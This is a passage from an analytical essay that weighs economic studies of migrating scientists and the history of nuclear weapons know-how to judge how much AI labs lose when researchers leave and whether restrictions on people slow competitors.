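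Companies may focus on files mainly because computers record downloads and uploads. It is harder to prove that an engineer chose a training setting from memory instead of working it out again. American courts have occasionally restricted former employees solely because of what they remembered. In 1995 a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of a competing job for about five months, because he could hardly avoid using what he knew of Pepsi's plans. California's courts reject that reasoning, so most labs would struggle to bring a similar case there.

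Labs may also hesitate to sue because they hire from one another. Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic within about a month in 2026, but it also recruits from competitors. If a company won a broad ruling against using remembered knowledge, competitors could later cite that ruling against its own recruits.

Still, Ding's conduct suggests that memory has limits. He risked prison to copy more than 1,000 files, and he would have had little reason to do so if he could have rebuilt the systems from memory. Someone who leaves with a secret that fits into a few sentences doesn't need to copy anything and is unlikely to appear in a court record.

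## Economic studies of scientists and inventors who move

Economists have followed large numbers of scientists, engineers and other skilled workers who changed employers, emigrated or lost a colleague. The AI companies described so far provide far fewer moves, and nearly all of those were deliberate. Meta picked researchers it expected to be good, and Mistral's founders left because they expected to succeed, so any later success may not be a result of the move itself. Some economic studies largely avoid this problem by using events that the people affected did not choose, such as a purge, an air raid or a colleague's death. If a government sacks a physicist for being Jewish, the reason is unrelated to how well the physicist's department was doing, so a later decline in the department's research probably comes from the loss.

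### Scientists and buildings

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and some political opponents from German universities, and Allied bombers later damaged many university buildings. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used both shocks to compare how losing scientists and losing facilities affected science departments' output. In the short run, a 10% loss of scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and a 10% loss of facilities reduced it by 0.05. If output followed a bell curve, these losses would move an average department down to about the 42nd and 48th percentiles, respectively. The effect of the bombing wore off, but the loss of scientists still reduced output in the long run.

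This comparison may not mean that governments should worry more about researchers than about chips, because universities could rebuild after the war, while US export controls aim to stop Chinese companies from doing the equivalent. If companies can't replace equipment, a shortage of it might last as long as a shortage of people. The comparison also ignores cost, since 10% of a department's staff and 10% of its buildings may not be worth the same.

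The dismissals also did much of their harm by weakening later hiring, which had little to do with what the dismissed scientists knew. Losing stars hurt departments far more than losing other scientists, which Waldinger attributes to the stars' role in attracting other successful people. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) summarises his related studies, which found that the affected departments made weaker appointments afterwards. The professors who stayed published about as much as before. Similarly, an AI lab that loses a famous researcher may have trouble recruiting good candidates even if its existing staff continue to work well.

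### The chemists who went to America

Moser and colleagues then studied what the United States gained. Of 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of those later worked in the United States. The researchers examined 166 classes of technology in which German academic chemists held US patents, including 60 in which at least one patent belonged to a chemist who had fled to the United States. They counted patents by American inventors in every class, excluding the émigrés' own.

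| Classes of technology | Patents per class per year before 1933 | After 1933 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with an émigré's patent | 149.3 | 287.3 | 138.0 |
| 106 with patents by other German chemists only | 218.4 | 248.6 | 30.2 |

American inventors' output grew by about 108 more patents per class per year in the émigrés' fields than in the others. After adjusting for the age of each technology and other differences, Moser and colleagues estimated the gain at 75.4 patents, or 31% of the average in the comparison classes.

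The émigrés could have drifted into fields that were about to boom anyway. To deal with this, the researchers looked at where the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they could hardly have been planning careers in America. American inventors gained 57.8 extra patents a year in those classes. But the classes were only about 34 percentage points more likely than others to become émigré fields, so the effect of an émigré field itself must have been larger:

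$$\frac{57.8}{0.339} \approx 170$$

That is an increase of 71%, which fits historical accounts in which anti-Semitism kept many émigrés out of the most promising fields. The chemical company DuPont, for example, rejected Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, for looking too Jewish. Neither percentage is very reliable, though, because many of the year-by-year effects were no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for each class's earlier trend.

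Americans who were already patenting in these fields did not become more productive and, if anything, became slightly less likely to patent. (Moser and colleagues cite a similar result for American mathematicians, who published less after Soviet colleagues arrived in the 1990s and competed with them for journal space.) The gain came from people new to these fields. About 58 more inventors entered each émigré field every year than would otherwise have done so, and three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had eight patents in total before 1933 and 568 afterwards, although some increase was inevitable because the group includes only people who patented something.

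If the same is true in AI, a veteran may do more for a company by training beginners than by advising its established researchers. The émigrés' effect was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, about twenty years after they arrived. The effect should come sooner in AI, since recent graduates at DeepSeek learned to run large training jobs in about 18 months. But a government that wants to delay a competitor by a year or two would probably gain little from blocking this influence, because a newcomer's field takes longer than that to grow.

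### When a firm learns from the people it hires

Patents help trace knowledge because each one cites related earlier inventions. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2010) used these citations to test whether firms make more use of an inventor's earlier work after hiring her. They found that firms already cited their future recruits' patents more often than similar patents before the move, so studies that count only later citations overstate the effect of hiring. Singh and Agrawal instead compared the change in citations to recruits' patents after the move with the change for similar patents.

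Hiring still had a large effect. A firm's use of a recruit's earlier inventions rose by about 202%. In raw numbers, the firm went from citing one in 71 of them each year to about one in 25. But almost half of the increase came from the recruit citing her own earlier work, and only a third came from inventors at the firm who had not collaborated with her. The researchers expected her share to shrink as colleagues picked up her ideas, but it hardly did.

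So the firm had gained mostly because the recruit kept using what she knew, and it could lose much of that gain if she left. A company therefore has good reason to worry when recruits leave after a few months. For the same reason, a competitor that hires one researcher for a year may learn much less than the researcher knows.

Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. The engineers were more likely to bring knowledge with them if the new employer was less tied to its own past technology, if their expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and if they worked outside its core business. Esade's *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge* offers an explanation for the first condition: when the parts of a company's approach fit closely together, employees may resist a newcomer's methods, however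 good they are. This evidence suggests that a company starting its first language model would learn more from a veteran than ByteDance learned from Yonghui Wu, because ByteDance already had a good model.

Song and colleagues also found that engineers who moved between countries transferred knowledge about as well as those who moved within one. This supports the worry behind restrictions on people, because it suggests that crossing a national border does little by itself to make an engineer's knowledge less useful.

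### Samsung's returning engineers

The case most like the present contest over AI is South Korea's entry into memory chips in the 1980s. *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) begins with a small statistical test of 28 engineers who had patented for American chip firms and then for Korean or Taiwanese ones. After moving, these engineers cited their former employers' patents more often than chance would explain. The paper then uses interviews and company documents to show what such engineers did at Samsung.

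In 1983 Samsung entered the memory chip business and opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley. It hired Korean engineers who had worked at IBM, Intel and other American companies. Korean firms sometimes paid such recruits three or four times as much as their own chief executives. Within six months the laboratory had mastered the design and production of 64-kilobit memory chips, which competitors had predicted would take more than three years. Ten months later it had its own design for the next generation. In 1994 Samsung became the first company to develop a 256-megabit chip, with a team led by a former Stanford researcher who had advised Intel.

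In 1989, 14 of Samsung's 36 development team leaders had worked abroad, 12 of them for American companies. Another 14 had graduate degrees from American universities but had not worked for American companies, and the other eight had neither studied nor worked abroad. Over time, engineers trained in Korea took over more of the senior posts.

Know-how could also reach Korea without the engineers moving there. Some of them did not want to live in Korea, so Samsung and its Korean competitors employed them in California and sent staff from Korea to learn from them. At its peak, Hyundai's laboratory there had 430 local employees. A rule that stopped American researchers from moving abroad would not have prevented this, but a rule restricting whom they could work for might have.

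The engineers were only part of the explanation. Korean chip firms signed 101 technology licences between 1983 and 1988, 66 of them with American companies. Equipment makers helped Samsung because it was the first to buy their newest machines. Samsung also spent 12.6% of its sales on research in 1987. But a licence could not replace experience, and Micron, the American company that sold Samsung its first memory designs, was very reluctant to reveal know-how that would help Samsung develop its own. Song and colleagues do not estimate how much longer Samsung would have taken without its returning engineers.

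Samsung acted as if individual engineers mattered. When Hyundai tried to hire two key engineers from Samsung, Samsung's chairman asked the president of South Korea to intervene, and both went back to Samsung.

### Stars who move alone or with colleagues

An expert whose success depends on colleagues and an employer's resources should do worse after leaving them. Boris Groysberg and colleagues tested this on Wall Street's star security analysts, who research companies' shares for clients of investment banks. Their work looks unusually easy to take to another bank because it seems to require little more than a desk and a telephone. Groysberg (2011) describes a widespread belief that a star at Goldman Sachs could do just as well at Morgan Stanley.

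Groysberg and Nanda's (2004) early version of *Can They Take It With Them?* provides the data, which cover 1988 to 1996. The later journal article of the same title reports that stars who changed firms did worse immediately and for at least five years. The decline depended heavily on where they went and with whom.

| Kind of move | Change in the star's performance |
|---|---|
| To a less capable firm | Among the largest declines |
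| Alone | Among the largest declines |
| To an equally capable firm | A decline lasting two years |
| To a more capable firm | No significant decline |
| With other members of the team | No significant decline |

The pattern implies that much of a star's performance depended on the old team and employer. These moves were voluntary, though, and the analysts who took colleagues along may have been the ones with the best offers. Performance was also measured by rankings based on clients' votes, so an analyst could fall because the new bank had a weaker sales force, even if the research was as good as ever.

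Investors seemed sceptical of such hires too. The stock market reacted worse when banks hired stars from more capable competitors than when they hired from equal or weaker ones. A company behind the AI frontier makes the same kind of hire when it recruits from a leading lab.

How well stars performed after a move also depended on the new job. According to *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues*, those who joined a bank to strengthen something it already did recovered after a short decline, while those who came to start a new activity were still doing worse in the long run. Stars who took a group of colleagues along preserved some of their performance. These results are compatible with the finding that hired engineers transfer more knowledge outside a firm's core business, because a newcomer can do worse than before and still teach a great deal to a firm where nobody could do the work.

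*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) deals better with the problem of choice. It uses American tax and patent records to follow inventors whose co-inventor died prematurely. Eight years later, the survivors earned about 4% less and had about 15% fewer citation-weighted patents than similar inventors who had not lost a collaborator. These declines did not come from survivors changing jobs, and disruption at their firms did not explain most of them. The effect was concentrated in close-knit teams, where people had built up experience of working together.

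The German professors who carried on as before had lost members of their department, many of whom they had presumably never worked with. Inventors who lost a close collaborator did worse. The effect of a loss seems to depend on whether the people had worked together.

These studies support treating team knowledge as separate from individual skill. They give some reason to expect more from Meta's recruits who had worked together at DeepMind and OpenAI than from equally able strangers. By this evidence, the three researchers who left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in a single week had even better prospects, because they moved together and to a more capable lab. A lone researcher who leaves OpenAI for a company with fewer chips and weaker software makes the kind of move after which analysts did worst. If AI resembles these professions, stopping a competitor from hiring whole teams would achieve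 more per person restricted than stopping it from hiring individuals.

### Studies of AI staff

Two recent studies follow AI workers directly, using hundreds of millions of job records from online professional profiles. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) examined hiring among more than 16,000 American companies between 2010 and 2023. Firms became more productive when they hired AI workers from companies that had invested heavily in AI. After adjusting for the number of workers, the benefit was two to three times as large as for other information technology.

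The benefit depended on how the previous employer worked. Firms gained much from hiring people who had worked at companies with few layers of management and a habit of quick experiments, and little from hiring people who had not. Wang and colleagues suggest that such companies produce generalists, who have seen more of the process and can pass on more of it. A lab that tells researchers only what they need to know, as Anthropic does, may therefore narrow their experience as well as limit the secrets they can repeat.

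*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which firms hired AI workers from which others between 2010 and 2022. The top tenth of hiring firms received 56% of the AI workers who moved in 2010 and 73% in 2022. Yet about 27% of the American firms most central to the network lost that status each year, compared with under 10% in networks of other workers. A firm that became more central by one standard deviation was worth about 2.3% more the following year, after allowing for the size of its workforce. But investors may value a firm for the same prospects that attract AI workers to it, so the link does not prove that hiring raised its value.

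Wang and colleagues measure firms' productivity and innovation, and Li and colleagues measure firms' market value and earnings. Neither study observes anyone building a frontier model. Li and colleagues identify AI jobs by keywords in job titles and descriptions, so their network includes Walmart, General Motors and JPMorgan Chase among its ten most central American firms. Someone who forecasts demand for a supermarket counts the same as someone who trains language models. Li and colleagues' data also end just as ChatGPT came out and exclude moves between the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The data do not cover China, so they cannot show what happens when a researcher leaves an American lab for a Chinese one.

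### From patents to frontier models

Most of these studies count things that one person or a small group can produce, such as a paper, a patent or a ranked report on a company's shares. Hundreds of people may contribute to one frontier model, which either works well or does not. Team knowledge is probably more important in building such a model than in stock analysts' work, so individuals may take even less of a lab's ability with them. Patent citations are a fair measure of whether a firm builds on a recruit's past work, but they record only published inventions, so they would miss an unpublished training recipe that a recruit reuses.

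People also differ widely around these averages. Half of the 26 chemists who went to America never held a US patent, while the other 13 held 157 between them. A government or company deciding about one AI researcher would want to know which half that person resembles, which it can't learn from an average effect.

Equipment is the largest difference between most of these fields and frontier AI. A chemist in 1935 needed a laboratory, but not a billion-dollar one, and an analyst needed hardly any equipment. People in such work can start producing again soon after they move, so the studies overstate how much people matter in a field where most of the budget goes to machines. The Korean chip industry is the main exception. Chip factories are very expensive, and the engineers succeeded there at companies that could also buy whatever machines they needed. Chinese AI companies can hire and train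 able researchers, but they cannot freely buy the best chips. Samsung's example suggests that restricting the movement of experienced people would do most to slow a well-equipped newcomer in its first few years, before it has trained its own.

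## Nuclear weapons design and the loss and copying of know-how

Making nuclear weapons, like making memory chips, takes expensive factories and experienced people, and governments have tried for eighty years to stop the spread of both. Some countries began their bomb programmes with stolen documents, some with people who had worked on an earlier bomb, and some with neither. Comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the documents and people helped. The United States has also had to relearn how to make a warhead material after most of the people who had made it were gone.

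In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that nuclear weapons designers rely partly on tacit knowledge, which dies out if nobody practises or teaches it. They conclude that after a long enough break, perhaps two generations, a country would have to reinvent much of the technology even if it still had the old diagrams and instructions. Most strategists think nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented, because the physics is public and will not be forgotten. MacKenzie and Spinardi base their argument on the history of the first atomic bombs, interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, and the records of other countries' programmes. It also forms a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

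### Los Alamos during the war

Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs, opened in 1943. Physicists already understood the basic idea and much of the theory, and some thought little else remained to be done. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, told a colleague that building a bomb would be easy once the country had produced enough nuclear material. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. An early plan called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

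Part of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of elsewhere, but the practical work was also much harder than the physicists had expected. They had to learn how to refine, cast and machine unfamiliar materials, and how to make many parts work together precisely. In 1944 they abandoned one of their planned designs because plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had tested. AI companies run a similar risk when they test a method on small models and then rely on it in a large training run.

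Some of the missing skill came from other fields. The laboratory hired biologists because they were good at handling small samples. Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid flow, gave the physicists much of their intuitive grasp of a problem they had been treating too mathematically. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this history does not prove the missing knowledge was tacit. Metallurgists and engineers may already have written down some of what the physicists lacked.

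### Designers' judgement

By the late 1980s, American designers simulated explosions with computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines. The designers interviewed by MacKenzie and Spinardi still did not think the programs were enough. One said the programs explained 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. Another called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured energy of the explosion came within 25% of it. Designers adjusted the programs to match earlier tests, but a test mostly showed the overall result. A program could therefore give the right answer for the wrong reasons and fail on the next design.

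Designers bridged the gap with their judgement of what would work and which parts of a simulation to trust. They estimated that a recruit with a good physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but could not, because it was "too dynamic". The United States had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s, according to one interviewee, and never more than 80. Senior colleagues reviewed every design intensively before production, so the judgement was partly collective.

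The factories had the same problem, because written specifications never covered everything and workers learned to fill the gaps. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, received 150 to 200 queries a month for each weapon system about whether a nick or scratch on some part mattered.

Some of the interviewees had a motive to stress tacit knowledge, because they were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear testing and wanted to show that simulations could not replace tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority who supported a ban also accepted that tacit knowledge mattered, as did the computer specialists, who had good reason to praise their own programs. But nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons that left little room for error. Simpler designs tolerate more error, so they may require less judgement.

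During a pause in testing from 1958 to 1961, staff came to trust their computer programs more, especially as some of the older designers left. After testing resumed, one explosion showed that they had badly underestimated the effect of ageing on many of the country's weapons.

### Copying a bomb with documents or with people

If explicit knowledge were enough, a country with a detailed description of a working bomb should have been able to build another much faster. MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled approximate dates for the countries that followed the United States.

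| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | Inside help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Los Alamos veterans and a manual written from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Scraps of Soviet data |

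Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who worked at Los Alamos as a member of the British mission, gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and description of the first American bomb, and the Soviet team decided to copy it. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people to staff the design laboratory. Officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later wrote that his staff "had to do all the same calculations and experiments" as the Americans. He had a reason to play down the spies' contribution, but the Soviet team did have to create a whole industry. The documents helped mostly by giving the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

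Britain's position was closer to that of a startup that hires from a leading lab. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. They had to leave their written records behind when the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, but they wrote a working manual from memory, hoping it would let Britain duplicate the American bomb without repeating the work.

Members of the British mission had worked in many parts of Los Alamos, but even together they had not seen everything. They could list the bomb's components but often did not know how to make them. They repeated experiments because they had left the detailed results in America. They badly wanted the safety of copying a design that had already worked, but they changed the design twice. A 1944 plan was for fewer than 400 staff across all of Britain's atomic research, including reactors. By the start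 of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

Britain had veterans who had worked on the bomb it wanted to copy, but it took longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents, and as long as France, which apparently had neither. The dates give no sign that experienced people saved years. The veterans may still have helped, since Britain spent less on fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) and other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff. France started eight years later, when more was public. All the times also include producing the fissile material, which could have taken longer than the design.

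Other cases support the same conclusion, with complications. American officials say that China gave Pakistan a proven design, but that Pakistan still needed several years to master part of it. From the mid-1970s, Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed, along with relevant software, but still had no bomb in 1991. It lacked skilled staff, but an Israeli air raid had also wrecked its reactor in 1981.

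Livermore had formal access to everything written down at Los Alamos, but its first two bombs failed in 1953, and it had no success until 1955. Its designers were trying something new, however, so these failures are weak evidence about whether documents are enough to copy an existing bomb.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a warhead that the US Navy carries on its submarine missiles. The United States made it in the 1980s and demolished the plant in the 1990s. When the country later decided to extend the life of its W76 warheads, it had to make Fogbank again in a new plant.

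The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found that problems with Fogbank delayed the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, spent $69 million solving them. The Herald quotes the auditors as explaining that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

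Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* reports that engineers had a tentative process for making Fogbank by March 2007, but the material had problems in the final tests. The agency made the work a top priority that September and needed about another year to succeed. A 2009 Los Alamos article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", gave an explanation that Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* summarizes as an impurity. The popular history site Historic Mysteries explains that the material needed this impurity, that modern cleaning had removed the substance that caused it, and that the original makers had not understood its importance.

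If so, better records or a few retired workers would have helped the engineers rebuild the old process, but the engineers could not have learned from either that the impurity mattered. Nobody had known that it did, and the old plant had got it right by accident. The laser laboratories Collins studied similarly built working lasers without knowing which details mattered.

The loss was also fairly small, at about a year and $69 million. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the auditors found bad management, not a lack of expertise, because the agency had a plan for this risk and did not carry it out properly. In a reply that the Center published, the agency accepts that retirements made the work harder, but describes the trouble as normal for any new production line and says the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. Both explanations can be true, since retirements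 created the problem and better management would probably have solved it sooner.

### A bomb designed from open sources

The best-known evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi comes from Livermore. In 1964 the laboratory asked physicists with recent doctorates to design a credible nuclear weapon using only published information. Two began the work on this project, called the Nth Country Experiment, and a third joined in 1965. The laboratory expected the project to take a year, but it took three. In April 1967 the physicists had a final design ready for a hypothetical test, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents. A Livermore weapons designer later told one of them that the bomb would have been roughly as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

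The laboratory took unusual care to keep its own experts from helping. The physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because even a surprised look might have given them a hint. They did very well, in what was therefore close to an ideal test of what able people can do without veterans.

But the physicists only produced a design. They assumed they would have laboratories, factories and a supply of plutonium, which would have been the main expense, according to the report. The facilities to make the plutonium would have cost about $60 million at the time and needed several hundred people to run them. The physicists also came from the top quarter of new American PhDs in their subject. According to the Nuclear Museum, two reviewers noted that the laboratory's calculations, made with programs the physicists did not have, disagreed with the physicists' results.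 Censors removed so much of the review that the size of the disagreement is unclear.

After the war, many people believed that a few pieces of paper could give another country the secret of the bomb. James Frank, who edited the project's report, told officials that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to pass on. The experiment shows that a small, talented group can work out a design from published sources, but Britain and the Soviet Union had most of their trouble building a bomb from a design.

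MacKenzie and Spinardi had accepted much of this objection. They agree that everyone now knows a bomb is possible, which makes others more willing to try and helps them see where to concentrate. The physicists at Livermore listed the same advantage over the scientists of 1943. MacKenzie and Spinardi also agree that the nuclear power industry and conventional weapons work can teach many of the relevant skills. They could not rule out an easier route to a crude weapon, because nearly all the successful programmes were meant to begin a sophisticated arsenal. They still argue that lost know-how would force a country to spend considerable time and effort on reinvention, perhaps long enough for others to notice.

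### Centrifuges and what one person can carry

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, makes a related objection about gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He argues that small teams in several countries developed them largely on their own. If he is right, a lack of tacit knowledge may not even stop a country from making fissile material, which most governments treat as the main barrier to building a weapon.

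The centrifuge is also a good example of know-how leaving a country in someone's head. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union after its forces captured him in the Second World War. He left in the 1950s without documents and rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia. His 1960 report put this knowledge in writing, and *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) notes that the report later helped Iraqi scientists with their centrifuges.

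Zippe could remember how to build a centrifuge, but more than twenty British scientists could not do the same for a bomb. This is probably because a centrifuge is compact enough for one person to understand most of it, whereas the bomb combined the work of thousands. Zippe had also worked on the centrifuge himself for years.

Centrifuge builders could lose time over small mistakes even with good documents. Iran had the materials and plenty of information, but many of its machines destroyed themselves because technicians had omitted a simple precaution during assembly. An experienced visitor could have spotted the mistake in a day. Iran's engineers eventually found it without one, and Carrigan thinks they probably lost weeks as well as the machines.

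### Where the nuclear workforces came from

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would move to countries that wanted a bomb. The United States paid for peaceful work to keep them at home. Carrigan found that the feared exodus never happened, although many scientists emigrated to the West. Countries that built nuclear weapons, or came close, relied almost entirely on their own citizens, but they often sent the first generation abroad for training, usually under a civilian energy programme. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

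Western governments were therefore watching for the wrong movement. They worried about Russians leaving Russia, while hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers went there to train at its reactors. But Carrigan's rule has exceptions. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 review for the CIA's journal, cites reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor.

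The pattern fits DeepSeek, whose researchers mostly trained in China, though some spent time at an American university. A rule that stopped employees of leading labs from joining Chinese companies would not affect these researchers. Limits on who may study or train abroad would affect them, but would also keep out many students who might otherwise stay and work in the United States.

Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" because it will probably not stop a determined country, but will make its weapons programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. Dennis's review relies heavily on MacKenzie and Spinardi, so its agreement with them is not independent evidence.

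It also points out that tacit knowledge can be built into a product. Laboratories once needed a technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA by the polymerase chain reaction, and now they buy a machine. Similarly, with free training software, a new AI team no longer has to work out for itself how to divide a model among many chips.

### Knowledge after testing stopped

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and the years that followed provided some evidence on MacKenzie and Spinardi's worry about retiring designers. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), by an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos, found plenty of anxiety among weapons staff, who joked that they were relics and dinosaurs. One engineer asked how to "save a dying culture". Yet nearly fifteen years after the last test, the study described the weapons programmes as "remarkably healthy". Many of the most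 experienced people had gone, but nobody had openly challenged the arsenal's credibility.

This is weaker evidence against uninvention than it looks. The government was spending several billion dollars a year on simulations and experiments to replace the tests, so the laboratories' work never really stopped. Without tests, nobody could check whether the staff's confidence was justified. The laboratories had also been confident in their programs during the testing pause that began in 1958.

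Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos has another explanation for why the knowledge seemed to survive. He treats tacit knowledge as something that groups renegotiate with each other, not as a stock that people hold until they retire. A laboratory and a factory that have worked together for decades can leave a lot unsaid. When the staff change, the two organisations have to decide again what needs explaining, and they write down some of what was tacit. On this view, departures do less permanent damage as long as the organisations keep working together.

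In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) also sees skill as only one part of a weapons complex, which needs materials, institutions and political support as well. He thinks a disarmed state determined to rebuild its weapons, whatever the time and cost, would probably succeed.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

Compute is the nearest equivalent in AI to fissile material. Both are expensive and easier to count than knowledge. The wartime workforce that built the plutonium reactors in Washington State peaked at 45,000, fifteen times the technical staff of Los Alamos. Compute is the best single predictor of a model's performance, but a company with too few chips can still build a weaker model, whereas a country without enough fissile material cannot build a bomb. Better methods can also make up for some of the missing chips, so know-how has a value for that company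 that it does not have for a country without uranium or plutonium.

Kemp's argument also raises the question of whether a newcomer could learn to make the scarce input itself. Limits on chip exports work only while other countries have trouble making advanced chips. Samsung's success with its returning engineers suggests that restrictions on people might protect more in chipmaking than in training models.

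AI researchers get feedback much faster than nuclear weapons designers did. The United States carried out about a thousand nuclear tests in 47 years, and designers could not put instruments in the most useful places without spoiling the explosion. AI researchers can run small experiments every day and record any value inside a model while it trains. That probably explains why DeepSeek's graduates learned to run large training jobs in about 18 months, while weapons designers needed five to ten years to learn their work. Because people can learn these AI skills so quickly, a government has less to protect.

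The largest training runs are more like nuclear tests, because they are rare and extremely expensive. Researchers plan them using formulas fitted to smaller runs, just as designers used programs fitted to earlier explosions. The formulas can be very accurate. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final prediction error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But the formulas predict a model's abilities less reliably than its error, and they are little help in predicting what will go wrong with the hardware. A veteran's judgement is probably most useful for these problems.

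The analogy is weakest for copying. Two weapons made to the same design were never quite the same, because materials, suppliers and workers changed, but a copy of a model's weights is exact. The Soviet Union needed four years and a new industry to make use of Fuchs's documents, whereas a thief with a model's weights and enough chips could run the model almost at once. An exact copy of an AI company's training code would also include any details that matter without anyone knowing it, as the impurity in Fogbank did. Code depends on the data and machines around it, though, so a thief who had the code might still struggle to train the next model.

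For the same reason, a long break would do much less to uninvent AI. Weights and code do not decay in storage, so today's systems would still work, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it. If governments stopped all very large training runs for twenty years, people might lose the skill of managing them, but they could still practise on smaller models.

AI researchers have also published far more than weapons designers have. American law treats new information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it, so the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment needed security clearances to handle their own work. Nobody could obtain a working bomb to take apart. A new AI team can download complete models and read how their developers trained them, so it starts with much more than the physicists at Livermore had in 1964.

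A country that wants a first atomic bomb also has a fixed goal. The Soviet Union took four years to copy a 1945 design, and the result was as frightening in 1949 as it would have been in 1946. A company that took four years to match GPT-4, released in March 2023, would finish in March 2027 with an outdated model. Slowing a competitor down by a year or two therefore matters much more when the frontier keeps moving.

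Missing know-how matters less if a government is worried about a fixed level of ability, such as a model that can help make a biological weapon. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach that level, by a factor of 19 to 64 in four years at the rates estimated for 2012 to 2023. A newcomer without the know-how would still be delayed, but would need far fewer chips by the end of the delay.

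In AI, as in nuclear weapons, one group's success can show others that a project is feasible. Britain's 1952 test persuaded French officials that a country other than a superpower could build a bomb, and OpenAI's preview of o1 showed other companies that reasoning models were worth the chips they required. Keeping researchers from changing jobs cannot make such information secret again.

The British experience probably applies too, at least to a company that has to build its own software and train its own people. More than twenty able scientists who had worked on the original bomb could not reproduce it quickly, because each had seen only part of the work and the rest of the organisation was missing. A few researchers from OpenAI would face the same difficulty at a company with no experience of large training runs. Someone who knows a single compact method is in a better position, closer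 to Zippe's. Restrictions on people would have to cover everyone who knew such a method, and would stop working as soon as one of them, or anyone else, wrote it down.
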